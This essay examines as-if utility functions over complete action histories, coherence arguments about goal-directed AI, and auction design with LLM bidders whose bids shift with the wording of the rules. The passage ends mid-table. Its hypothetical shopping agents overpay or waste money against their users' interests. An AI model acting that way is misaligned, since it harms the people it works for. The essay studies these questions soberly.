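# As-if utility over full action histories: why it rules nothing out, and which restriction mechanism design needs

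## Utility, outcomes and mechanisms: the background

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent's choices might lead to, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent acts as if it maximizes utility when its choices are the ones that would maximize some such function. Mechanism design, the study of how to design rules for auctions, school admissions and other markets, relies heavily on this idea. Roughgarden, a computer scientist, calls the field "the science of rule-making" in a textbook lecture on auctions. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Multi-Agent Systems* describes it as game theory run in reverse, with a designer who does not know the participants' utility functions and looks for a game in which they behave as desired whatever those functions are.

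Suppose a designer wants to auction an advertising slot and expects some of the bidders to be AI agents. The vendor of one agent assures the designer that the agent "maximizes some utility function". The designer chooses the auction's rules based on assumptions about how bidders rank the possible results. Whether the assurance is relevant to that choice depends on which outcomes the function ranks, and the vendor has not specified them.

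Someone giving such an assurance could cite published research. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 large language models (LLMs) many pairs of these descriptions, asked which state in each pair they would prefer, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The fit was better for larger models, and the researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge in LLMs. Defining "coherent" helps show what a designer can take from such a result.

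### Preferences and representation theorems

A preference ordering ranks a set of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives two conditions for such an ordering. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.

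The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent owns A and prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. It swaps A for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a small sum to swap C for A. It now owns A again but has less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle.

If an agent has complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of options, it can rank the options from worst to best and number them in that order, giving the same number to options it is indifferent between. Those numbers are a utility function. Conversely, any preferences represented by a utility function are complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive. This is the simplest representation theorem, a kind of theorem on which preferences can be described as maximizing some function if and only if they meet certain conditions.

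According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory*, a rational agent in this theory need not see itself as maximizing expected utility or even have the concept. An as-if utility function summarizes an agent's choices, which may fit the function perfectly even if the agent never computes it.

In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) gives two reasons to expect AI agents to fit such a description. Agents with circular preferences lose money to those who exploit them, so competition may eliminate them, and reinforcement learning trains agents against an explicit numerical reward. He qualifies both reasons, noting that exact maximization over every possible course of events would take unbounded computing power and that a trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own goal.

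The measurements on LLMs are mixed. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome (religions, animals, countries and policies). The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a stricter condition. If an LLM picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it should pick x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Every standard model of one ranking plus random noise implies this. All the LLMs in the study violated the condition on every dataset, by more than sampling error could explain.

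These findings are compatible. A single ranking may predict most choices well while the rest depart from it systematically, and statistical significance does not measure how large those departures are. For an auction, the more worrying result is probably in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, by Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026). They asked six LLMs how much a described person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. An agent that bids for a customer has to make the same kind of judgment about how much somebody else would pay.

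### Adding risk: the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Utilities that only rank outcomes cannot settle choices under risk. If an agent ranks Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff from worst to best as holiday destinations, the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 200 represent that ranking equally well. But a one-in-ten chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam has a lower expected utility than a sure trip to Bangkok on the first scale, and a higher one on the second. Preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, provide the missing information. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, an agent is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must therefore have utility 0.75.

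John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when this procedure works. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Suppose the agent's preferences over the lotteries are complete and transitive, and meet two further conditions:

- Continuity: if the agent ranks three lotteries from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to it as the middle one.
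- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

Then there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility meets all four conditions.

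Once the outcomes are fixed, these conditions exclude real behaviour. The economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in 1953 that shows it. In the first, a person can have $2,400 for certain, or draw one of 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. In the second, the person chooses between 34 tickets in 100 that pay $2,400 and 33 in 100 that pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first and the chance of $2,500 in the second. Let nothing have utility 0. The first choice then requires

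u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500) + 0.66 u(2400), or 0.34 u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500),

and the second requires 0.33 u(2500) > 0.34 u(2400). No utility function over sums of money satisfies both.

The contradiction depends on defining utility over sums of money. To the person choosing, walking away with nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be a worse outcome than walking away with nothing in the second problem. If so, these are two different outcomes, and the contradiction disappears. The theorem does not determine which list of outcomes is right, so whoever applies it has to supply the list.

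### Histories, policies and outcome spaces

The list of outcomes is fairly obvious for a single choice among holidays, but not for an agent that acts many times. A very simple example is enough to show why.

A history is the full sequence of what an agent has observed and done, either up to some moment or over a whole run. For example, a robot goes through either a left door (L) or a right door (R), comes back, and chooses again. It observes only which door it went through. Its history is L or R before the second choice, and LL, LR, RL or RR at the end of the run.

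A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history. The robot's policy has to settle three things: what to do at the start, what to do after L, and what to do after R. With two options each time, there are eight policies. "Go left, then switch" and "go left, then repeat" agree at the start and part ways afterwards. A policy also covers histories that never come about under it, so a robot that always starts with L still has an entry for what it would do after R. (Policies may be random as well, giving a probability for each action, but the robot can do without that.)

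The outcome space is the set of things the utility function may tell apart. Whatever it leaves out cannot affect utility. Three candidates for the robot:

- the complete history, with LL, LR, RL and RR as four separate outcomes;
- the number of times it used the left door, which is 0, 1 or 2;
- the last door it used, L or R.

Under the first, the robot may prefer LR to RL. Under the second, it cannot, because the robot uses the left door once in both. Under the third, LR and RR are the same outcome, so the robot's first move does not affect its utility.

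Researchers have used both fine and coarse outcome spaces. Levine gives the set of trajectories as an example of an outcome space for the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, where a trajectory is a complete course of events, including states of the world hidden from the agent. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, also start from whole trajectories and note that the theorem applies to them with no extra assumptions. However, each trajectory counts as an entirely separate item, and the best action may depend on everything that happened before. The paper then adds conditions that simplify the utility function. The strongest requires that only the starting and final states matter, which suits chess or freestyle swimming but not gymnastics or diving, where judges score the performance itself.

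An auction designer usually hopes that bidders are swimmers.

### Mechanisms, values and payments

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages into payments and an allocation, which specifies who receives what. The messages can be bids, rankings or answers to yes/no questions. The lecture slides *mechanism design with money* define a single-item auction as two functions of the list of bids, one that picks the winner and one that gives each bidder's payment. First-price and second-price auctions both pick the highest bidder. They differ only in what the winner pays, which is the winner's own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

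Each bidder has a value for the item, which is the most it would be willing to pay. The value is private if the bidder knows it and would not revise it after learning what the others think the item is worth. In experiments, the researcher usually assigns the value, telling the subject or the model "this item is worth $10 to you", in order to compare the bid with it.

The standard assumption about what bidders want is quasi-linear utility:

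utility = value of the allocation − payment.

In a one-item auction, the winner's utility is its value for the item minus the price, and a loser who pays nothing gets zero. This formula makes three assumptions. Each dollar paid lowers a bidder's utility by the same amount, however much it has already spent. A loser does not care which rival won. The outcome space contains only allocations and payments, so a bidder gets no satisfaction from winning as such or from having bid in a particular way.

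In a direct mechanism, participants report their preferences, as in an auction where each bidder states what the item is worth to it. The mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting one's true preferences is optimal whatever the other participants do. Bidders then don't have to guess each other's plans, and the designer can expect truthful reports without a theory of how bidders would guess.

### The second-price auction, sealed and on a clock

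In a second-price sealed-bid auction all bidders submit their bids at the same time, without seeing the others. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Take a bidder with a value of 10 and one rival:

| Bid | Utility if the rival bids 7 | Utility if the rival bids 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) |
| 10 | 3 (wins, pays 7) | 0 (loses) |
| 13 | 3 (wins, pays 7) | −2 (wins, pays 12) |

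If a bidder values the item at 10 and the highest rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 wins and pays 7. Lowering the bid from 10 to 8 therefore saves nothing, and lowering it to 6 forgoes a gain of 3. Bidding above 10 makes no difference here, but against a rival bid of 12 it can mean winning at a loss. The highest rival bid sets the price, and the bidder's own bid determines only whether they buy at that price. By bidding 10, they buy whenever the price is below 10 and don't buy whenever it is above. No other bid does better against any rival bid, so bidding one's value is a dominant strategy.

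In a first-price auction, by contrast, the bidder would gain nothing by winning with a bid of 10, and would do best to guess the 7 and bid just above it.

The ascending clock auction, when bidders stay until the price reaches their values, gives the same allocations and payments as the sealed auction when bidders bid their values. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran it with LLM bidders in *Engineering Simplicity*. In their version, the price starts at zero and rises in steps of 50 cents. At each price, every remaining bidder says whether it stays or leaves, without being told whether others have left. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last one left. A bidder with a value of 10 does best to stay until the price reaches 10. If its rival leaves at 7, it wins and pays 7. If the rival would have stayed until 12, it leaves at 10 and pays nothing.

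The two formats therefore differ in framing, which is how a mechanism is worded or carried out, rather than in the allocations and payments it makes available. The change of format should not affect a bidder that cares only about the item and the money and makes no mistakes. It did affect the language models tested by Zhu and colleagues, who ran three-bidder auctions with assigned values between $0 and $49. On average, Gemma 3 27B bid $5.30 below its value in the sealed auction and dropped out of the clock auction $0.30 below it. The gap shrank from $3.30 to $0.50 for GPT-4o, and by about $0.40 each for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

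These are old models, and the researchers picked them because they still make errors. Stronger models bid almost exactly their value in the ordinary sealed auction. But when the instructions described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, which is the same rule in other words, Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to missing it by $8.70 on average. In many of those cases it had carefully worked out the best bid for a first-price auction. The new wording did not affect GPT-5. Sonnet 5's plans suggest confusion about the rules more than a preference for low bids, but a designer who had counted on truthful bids would have got the wrong prices either way.

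### The order of the work

A designer who has a vendor's assurance that an agent maximises utility should first ask what behaviour the assurance excludes. It may exclude none, since any behaviour fits some utility function if the function may range over complete histories. The designer should then choose an outcome space, which turns the assurance into a claim that could be false. The auction also needs a specific restriction, which is that the agent must rank pairs of allocation and payment in the same way whatever mechanism, message or wording leads to them. A utility function that fits the agent's choices over parrots and property rights does not establish this, so the designer has to test it by varying the framing while holding the allocations and payments fixed. If the agent fails, the designer has to change the agent, the auction format or the way the instructions explain the rules.

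## Building a utility function that fits any behaviour

The proof that any behaviour fits some utility function over complete histories takes a few lines. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave this proof in 2018, in an essay on whether theorems about rational choice show that advanced AI will pursue goals. Others had made the observation before him.

### The construction

Take a deterministic policy, which is one that gives a single action after every history. Write h for the history so far and a for the action the agent takes next. Then define

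U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent receives this amount at every step, and the utility of a whole run is the total. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates Shah's point with a creature that lies on the ground twitching. In each situation, defined as the entire history of the world so far, the creature gets 1 for the twitch it actually makes and 0 for anything else, so it maximizes its utility perfectly.

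Suppose a robot chooses twice between a left door (L) and a right door (R), and its policy is to go left first and then switch. If it had gone right first, it would also have switched, so the policy goes left after R.

| Complete history | First door | Second door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LR | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| RL | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LR, which is what the robot does, has the highest total. The same method gives a utility function for each of the other seven policies. It also works for longer runs if they all have the same length, because a run that follows the policy at all n steps scores n, and a run with any mismatch scores at most n − 1. If the policy randomizes, U can give 1 to every action the policy might take. The agent then maximizes U whichever of these actions it picks, but U doesn't determine how often it picks each one.

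Nothing in the recipe depends on what the agent is like. It needs only the policy, and it works for a thermostat.

### Runs that can end

In a clock auction, runs differ in length because a bidder who leaves has no more choices to make. For example, a bidder's policy might be to leave at the opening price. If the bidder stayed at that price instead, it would then stay at the next two prices and leave at the fourth.

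Leaving at once earns one point and ends the run. Staying at the opening price earns nothing, but if the auction continues, the bidder can follow its policy for three more steps and collect three points. A maximizer of U would therefore stay, so U fails to reproduce the policy it was built from.

The fix is to give no reward from the first mismatch onwards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which Shah cited as a precedent, already had this feature, and one of its authors pointed out the difference to him. The paper starts from a set H of acceptable histories and rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. H singles out one policy if it contains exactly the histories that policy can produce. Once an agent departs from the policy, its history always includes the departure and can never belong to H again, so all its later rewards are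 zero. Shah replied that he had been thinking of runs that never end, where either version works.

The repaired function has a small gap of its own. After a mismatch every continuation earns zero, so the function no longer reproduces what the policy would have done from there. Subtracting a point for each mismatch, and paying nothing for a match, closes this gap as well:

| Bidder's choices at successive prices | One point per match | Nothing after the first mismatch | Minus one per mismatch |
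|---|---|---|---|
| leave (its policy) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| stay, stay, stay, leave | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| stay, leave | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Under the last of these scoring rules, following the policy scores 0 and any departure from it scores less, however long the run. A bidder that has already departed once still does best by returning to its policy.

In reward modeling, user feedback trains one model to give rewards, and those rewards train the agent. The paper on reward modeling aimed to show that the right rewards could in principle prevent every undesirable incentive it listed, such as an incentive to resist being switched off. It proves that if H is not empty, some reward function exists whose optimal policies produce only histories in H. It then lists what this leaves open: whether the reward model can represent that function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalize correctly, and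 whether the trained agent's behaviour comes close enough to H. A vendor who has shown only that a utility function exists has just as much left to show.

### A trader who pays to go round in circles

The construction also answers the money pump argument, which *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates with an agent that pays a penny for each swap of pizza toppings.

Take a trader who owns an apple and accepts every swap on offer, at a penny each. It swaps the apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry, and the cherry for an apple. Suppose its utility is quasi-linear, with a value v in pennies for each fruit. The three swaps then require

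v(banana) − 1 > v(apple),

v(cherry) − 1 > v(banana),

v(apple) − 1 > v(cherry).

Adding these up gives −3 > 0. No values for the three fruits can explain what the trader did.

When utility is defined over complete histories, it is easy to find a function U that fits the trader's behaviour. The trader's policy is to accept, so U equals the number of swaps it accepts. Accepting all three has utility 3, and keeping the original apple has utility 0. The trader ends up with an apple and three pennies fewer, but U treats "an apple after three swaps" and "an apple that never left my hands" as different outcomes and ranks the first higher.

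Under U, the trader has paid three pennies for what it likes best, so the pump no longer works as an argument that the trader fails by its own standards. That argument relied on the trader paying to end up with something it likes less than what it had at the start.

The excuse is sometimes a good one. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to get to Paris and then pays again to get home. An airline that claimed to have money-pumped the traveller would be wrong, because the traveller wanted to spend time in Paris. A record of payments doesn't show whether the fruit trader is like this traveller or just confused. Either way, anyone with some fruit can keep collecting a penny per swap until the trader runs out of pennies.

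### A bidder who changes with the wording

Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction faces one rival, who is certain to bid 5. The bidder bids 7 when the instructions use wording A and 3 when they use wording B, although both wordings describe the same rules. It therefore wins and pays 5 under A, but loses and pays nothing under B.

If the bidder's utility is its value for the item minus the price, bidding 7 is optimal only if the value is at least 5, and bidding 3 is optimal only if the value is at most 5. Only a value of exactly 5, which makes the bidder indifferent about winning at a price of 5, fits both bids.

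But the bidder observes the instructions, so they are part of its history. If U(A, 7) = 1, U(B, 3) = 1, and U is 0 for every other bid under either wording, the bidder maximizes utility in both auctions. The vendor's assurance is therefore true of this bidder, and it would still be true if the bidder bid 0 under a third wording and 400 under a fourth.

U is also useless to the designer. A bid of 7 under wording A earns one point whether the bidder wins or loses, and whatever they pay, so even a designer who knew U exactly could not work out from it what the item is worth to the bidder. The designer could predict bids under wordings that U already covers, but not under a new one, because extending U requires running the new auction and writing down the result.

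In auctions that Zhu and colleagues ran, Claude Sonnet 5 bid differently when only the description of the second-price rule changed. A utility function over histories fits the bids under both descriptions perfectly.

### Why the consistency conditions find no fault

Conditions such as transitivity compare choices that share an alternative. An observer can show that an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C only if the B it takes in one choice is the same as the B it gives up in another. This is easy when outcomes are fruits, because a banana counts as a banana in every choice, but the same complete history hardly ever appears in two choices.

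At any moment, an agent's options are the complete histories that continue its history so far. If neither of two moments leads to the other, as with the auction under wording A and the auction under wording B, they have no options in common, because histories that have diverged never merge again. So no choice at one moment can contradict a choice at the other.

If one moment does lead to the other, the later options are a subset of the earlier ones. An agent that is following its policy takes the complete history it was already on course for. An agent that has strayed takes a history it had earlier passed over, which a ranking can place lower, so there is no contradiction here either. Adding chance to the environment turns the options into lotteries over histories, but following the policy still produces no mismatches whatever happens by chance, so a function that subtracts a point per mismatch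 still fits.

The agent therefore satisfies all the conditions without any restriction on its behaviour. The construction draws every available distinction between outcomes, whereas the philosophers James Dreier and John Broome have both asked which distinctions an agent is entitled to draw.

### What the agent would have chosen otherwise

Shah concedes that "this agent maximizes expected utility" is no longer an empty claim once we know the agent's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning everything it would do in situations that do not arise. He does not think this affects his conclusion about AI, because we don't have that knowledge when we argue about intelligent agents in general.

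A policy has an entry for every history, including those that never come about, but the entries cover only the choices that one environment offers. The robot at the doors never gets to choose between just LL and RL, because by its second choice it has already gone left or right, and one of the two is out of reach. Its policy shows only that it ranks LR at the top and RL above RR. The construction fills in the rest of the ranking arbitrarily.

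Suppose an experimenter now asks the robot to choose between two complete runs at a time. The robot picks LL over RL, RL over RR, and RR over LL. These choices are consistent with everything the robot did at the doors, but no utility function over the four complete histories can fit them.

This result can rule out a utility function for the robot only if the same runs appear in more than one choice. An experimenter can easily arrange this with software by restarting a saved copy from the same state and changing the pair on offer. The outcome must also exclude the pair on offer. If the pair counts as part of the history, then "LL, when the alternative was RL" and "LL, when the alternative was RR" are separate outcomes, and a utility function fits again. No experiment can prevent this, because the person making the claim decides what counts as an outcome.

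The same is true of the auction. An experimenter can run identical copies of the bidder under wordings A and B and observe bids of 7 and 3. These bids refute the vendor's claim only if the vendor has said that the wording is not part of the outcome.

### Does coherence exert pressure anyway?

Shah was arguing against the inference that a superintelligent agent will be goal-directed because it will be coherent. An agent is coherent if its preferences satisfy conditions such as those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It is goal-directed in the ordinary sense if it behaves similarly across situations and accumulates resources. The twitching creature is coherent but not goal-directed in this sense, so coherence alone cannot establish that an agent will be goal-directed.

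Grace thinks this shows less than it seems to. Her first objection is that Shah's argument is about logical implication, but what matters is probability. Coherence can make some behaviours more likely than others without making any of them impossible. She says it is hardly informative that no sequence of actions has probability zero.

She also argues that an agent is not coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. On her view, coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and its actual internal preferences and beliefs. Her example is Assistant-Bot, an imaginary agent that shops for its user. It offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and cannot attend the morning classes.

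Many utility functions fit this sequence. For example, Assistant-Bot might enjoy talking to the sales bot. But suppose it is actually driven by preferences for the user having a membership, having a better one, and having money, and it weighs these differently in each comparison. Then it is giving away money for nothing by its own standards. If it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to. Its makers have a similar reason to fix it, and if nobody does, coherent competitors may replace it.

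Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first is enjoying the evening, and the second is stuck because the partners disagree about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off. Similarly, an incoherent agent is likely to change in a way that an agent with unusual tastes is not.

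Suppose an agent will trade anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, with no settled rate. She also thinks that, under pressure to be consistent, the agent will more likely settle on about twelve than start to care about one particular sequence of red and blue. This kind of change makes the agent better at getting what it wants, because it removes waste and leaves what the agent cares about roughly unchanged.

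One of her qualifications applies to the bidder who changes with the wording. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days is already consistent, so it has no internal reason to change. The same is true of a bidder that really does want the item more under wording A. The pressure to change comes from the person the agent works for. Grace imagines a user who would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and whose AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The user and the AI together could have done better, so the user has a reason to change or replace the AI.

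Nobody knows how strong such pressures are. Grace notes that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years and still make Allais's choices, but that engineers can change computers much faster than evolution changes people. Her position in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) is that advanced AI need not be coherent or goal-directed, but that there is some pressure towards both if it starts with a minimal level of goal-directedness.

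Shah told Grace that this looked good to him. They had already found, in the comments under her post, that they disagreed about little. Grace distinguished weakly having goals, where an agent sometimes takes some aspect of outcomes into account, from strongly having them, where it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence arguments may move an agent from weak goals to strong ones. He had disputed the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all, and he doubted that an expert system or GPT-3 cares about anything. Rob Bensinger suggested that the title of Shah's essay was partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because "imply" can mean "make likely" in everyday English. He proposed "entail", which the title now uses.

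### Looking inside the agent, and looking for a short description

Richard Ngo raised a problem in the same discussion that remains unsolved. Grace's reply relies on preferences inside the agent, but she never says what those are. She comes closest in a footnote, which counts something as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This still describes behaviour, so Shah's construction applies to it.

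Ngo compared utility with the health points of a character in a computer game. Players can reason precisely about health points, which clearly have something to do with health, but nobody can say what a real patient's health points are. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a score with those properties would still greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it would help with triage, but he would not want anyone to use it to design an artificial liver.

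An auction designer needs to know how a bidder ranks allocations and payments, but not what produces that ranking. The designer therefore needs a claim about how the bidder behaves, and cannot accept a vendor's assurance about the bidder's "real" preferences instead.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, another reply to Shah, offers a criterion that does not require looking inside the system. A system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. Asking which move would help a chess program win is a good way to predict its play. For a robot that twitches, a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts as well as one that models the whole world and picks the action with the highest score under U, and it is much shorter. U does not help predict the twitches in advance, because nobody can write U down without already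 knowing them.

Shah objected to using this criterion as a warning sign for dangerous AI. He pointed out that many people without technical training predict their laptop best by supposing that it wants something, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. The criterion can still expose an empty claim. A policy for n successive choices between two doors has 2ⁿ − 1 entries, which is 3 for two choices and 1,048,575 for twenty, and a utility function built by the recipe must record all of them. By contrast, the four words "It bids its value" cover any number of second-price auctions, including future ones. If a vendor can state the utility function briefly and before the auction, the designer can check it against the bids.

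### Training on later results

Training is the obvious candidate for the step that Shah found missing. On this view, a trader could in theory have a utility function that ranks circular swaps highest, but ordinary training would not produce such a trader. Reinforcement learning usually scores an agent on later results, such as how much money it has at the end of a session. A trader that pays three pennies to get its apple back ends with less money than one that refused the swaps. Training will therefore weaken whatever made it accept them, just as natural selection works against animals that waste energy running in circles.

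This is a good reason to expect few circular traders among well-trained agents, but it adds a premise. The argument now claims that training makes an agent care about later results, and that an agent that competently pursues later results will avoid circular swaps. Coherence theorems bear on the second claim but don't support the first, because an agent could just as well have desires that are satisfied by acting at random without planning. Evidence for the first claim has to come from how developers train agents and what the agents learn.

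The premise also covers fewer cases than it seems to, because training penalizes a habit only where the habit reduces reward. Say the item is worth 7 to the bidder and the rival bids 5. Bidding 7 earns a profit of 2, and bidding 3 earns nothing. If training scores profit and includes both wordings, bidding 3 under wording B loses that profit each time, and training pushes the bid up. If every training auction used wording A, the habit of bidding low under B never reduced the score, and the bidder may still have it in the real auction. A designer who hears that training has fixed the problem should ask which results the training scored, and under which wordings.

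## Choosing an outcome space and counting what it rules out

A claim that an agent maximizes utility can turn out false only if whoever makes it has said what the utility may depend on. Once they have, anyone can find out how much the claim says by counting:

1. List everything the utility function may tell apart.
2. Write down the choices that a test will offer the agent.
3. Count all the ways the agent could respond.
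4. Count the responses that would maximize some utility function of the listed kind.

The difference between the two counts is how many possibilities the claim rules out. If the counts are equal, the agent cannot fail the test, so passing it provides no evidence.

### Choices among a few goods

Suppose an agent chooses once from each pair among an apple, a banana and a cherry. There are three pairs, so it can respond in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. If its utility depends only on the fruit, and it is never indifferent between two fruits, its utility function ranks them in one of six strict orders, each of which gives a different pattern of choices. This rules out the other two patterns, which are the cycle where it chooses apple over banana, banana over cherry and cherry over apple, and the reverse cycle.

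With n goods there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the agent can respond in 2^(n(n − 1)/2) ways, of which n! are transitive.

| Goods | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

An agent that tosses a coin for each pair passes the three-fruit test three times out of four, but it has almost no chance of passing with ten fruits.

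If utility instead depends on complete histories, which record the pair on offer, the three choices involve six outcomes, because an apple offered against a banana differs from an apple offered against a cherry. Each of the 8 patterns then fits a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent took and 0 to whatever it left. The same method fits all 64 patterns for four fruits and all 1,024 for five. A longer test still rules nothing out, because each new question adds two new outcomes.

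### Selten's measure of predictive success

The economist Reinhard Selten worked with theories that predict a set of possible results instead of a single one. A theory of this kind can always be right if it predicts a large enough set. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, examined a score that corrects for this, which he and a colleague had introduced six years earlier:

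m = r − a.

Here r is the hit rate, the share of observations that fall in the predicted set, and a is the area, the size of that set as a share of all possible outcomes.

Suppose 100 agents take the fruit test and 90 of them choose transitively. With three fruits, m = 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. With five, m = 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78. The hit rate is the same, but only the second result is impressive. For utility over full histories, r = 1 and a = 1, so m = 0 whoever the agents are, despite the perfect hit rate. Coin-tossers also score about 0 on the fruit test, because their hit rate roughly equals the area.

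The measure also helps interpret published results. Mazeika and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle in the largest language models. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so for a single triple m is above 0.24 out of a possible 0.25. The result rules something out because the researchers had fixed the outcomes in advance, as written descriptions.

Selten compared r − a with two alternatives, r/a and (r − a)/(1 − a), by asking which predicted set would score best under each if the true probabilities were known. Adding a pattern to the prediction raises r by that pattern's probability and raises a by one divided by the number of patterns. The best set under r − a therefore includes every pattern that is more likely than average, while the best set under r/a includes only the most likely. For example, a theory that names one ranking of five fruits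 and is right about 5% of people has an r/a of 0.05 × 1,024 = 51, whereas transitivity, with a 90% hit rate, has 7.7. Under r − a the scores are 0.05 and 0.78, which is surely the better assessment of a theory that is wrong about 95% of people. The best set under (r − a)/(1 − a) leaves out only the least likely pattern, so that measure favours theories that rule out too little. For full histories it is undefined, because it equals zero divided by zero.

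A designer usually has one agent to judge, so r is either 0 or 1. Passing the three-fruit test gives a score of 0.25, and passing the five-fruit test gives 0.88.

Economists faced this problem with data on what households buy. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, note that when purchases pass a consistency test, it is hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or the conditions are so weak that "almost anything goes". They applied Selten's measure to a panel of consumers and found that it can radically change how well the theory appears to do. Nobody can list every basket a household might have bought, so researchers usually estimate the area by drawing random baskets that cost as much as the real ones and counting how many pass.

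*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a related idea to score a single policy by comparing two methods of generating policies. The first method draws a reward function at random and then takes a policy that is close to optimal for it. The second draws the policy itself at random. A policy's score is its probability under the first method divided by its probability under the second.

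In the example of the robot at the two doors, a policy's score depends on the outcome space. If utility may depend on the complete run, there are 24 strict rankings of LL, LR, RL and RR, and each of the robot's eight policies is optimal after every history for exactly three of them. Every policy therefore scores 1, the same as a random policy. If utility may depend only on the last door, the four policies that end at the same door whichever door came first score 2, and the other four score 0. Xu and Rivera let reward depend on single steps, so their score could distinguish between policies. In 10,000 small random environments, the best clue that a policy came from a reward function was that it seldom chose actions that left the agent where it was.

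### The agent that likes everything equally

The counts for fruit assumed that the agent is never indifferent. Without that assumption, the claim again rules nothing out, even though the outcomes are fruits rather than histories. A utility function that gives every fruit the same number makes every choice a best choice, so it fits all 8 patterns, including the two cycles. A constant utility function does the same on any outcome space, however coarse.

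One remedy is to assume strict preferences, as the counts above do, but this assumption is sometimes false. An agent that likes three fruits equally, and has to pick one from each pair, will produce a cycle a quarter of the time if it picks at random, without being inconsistent.

A better remedy is to add something the agent always wants more of, such as money. We can add a penny to the fruit the agent refused and offer the choice again. If the agent was indifferent, it will now switch. But it might still take the apple over a banana and a penny, the banana over a cherry and a penny, and the cherry over an apple and a penny. Each fruit would then have to be worth at least a penny more than the one it was chosen over. No values for the fruits satisfy that, even if the agent may be indifferent in any of the three choices.

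Tests of shoppers rely on a weaker version of the same idea, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Under GARP, a decision maker who "accepts costs" (Nitsch et al., 2022) to choose one thing over another may never choose the second on another occasion unless the first then costs more. *GARP for Kids*, an experimental paper on children's choices, cites Hal Varian's proof that purchases satisfy this axiom exactly when they maximize some utility function that is continuous, concave and locally non-satiated. The last condition means that close to any basket there is another the buyer would like better. Without it, the theorem would allow a constant utility function, which any purchases maximize.

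Take a shopper with $10 to spend on two occasions:

| Prices | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| apples $1, bananas $2 | 2 apples, 4 bananas | $10 | $8 |
| apples $2, bananas $1 | 4 apples, 2 bananas | $10 | $8 |

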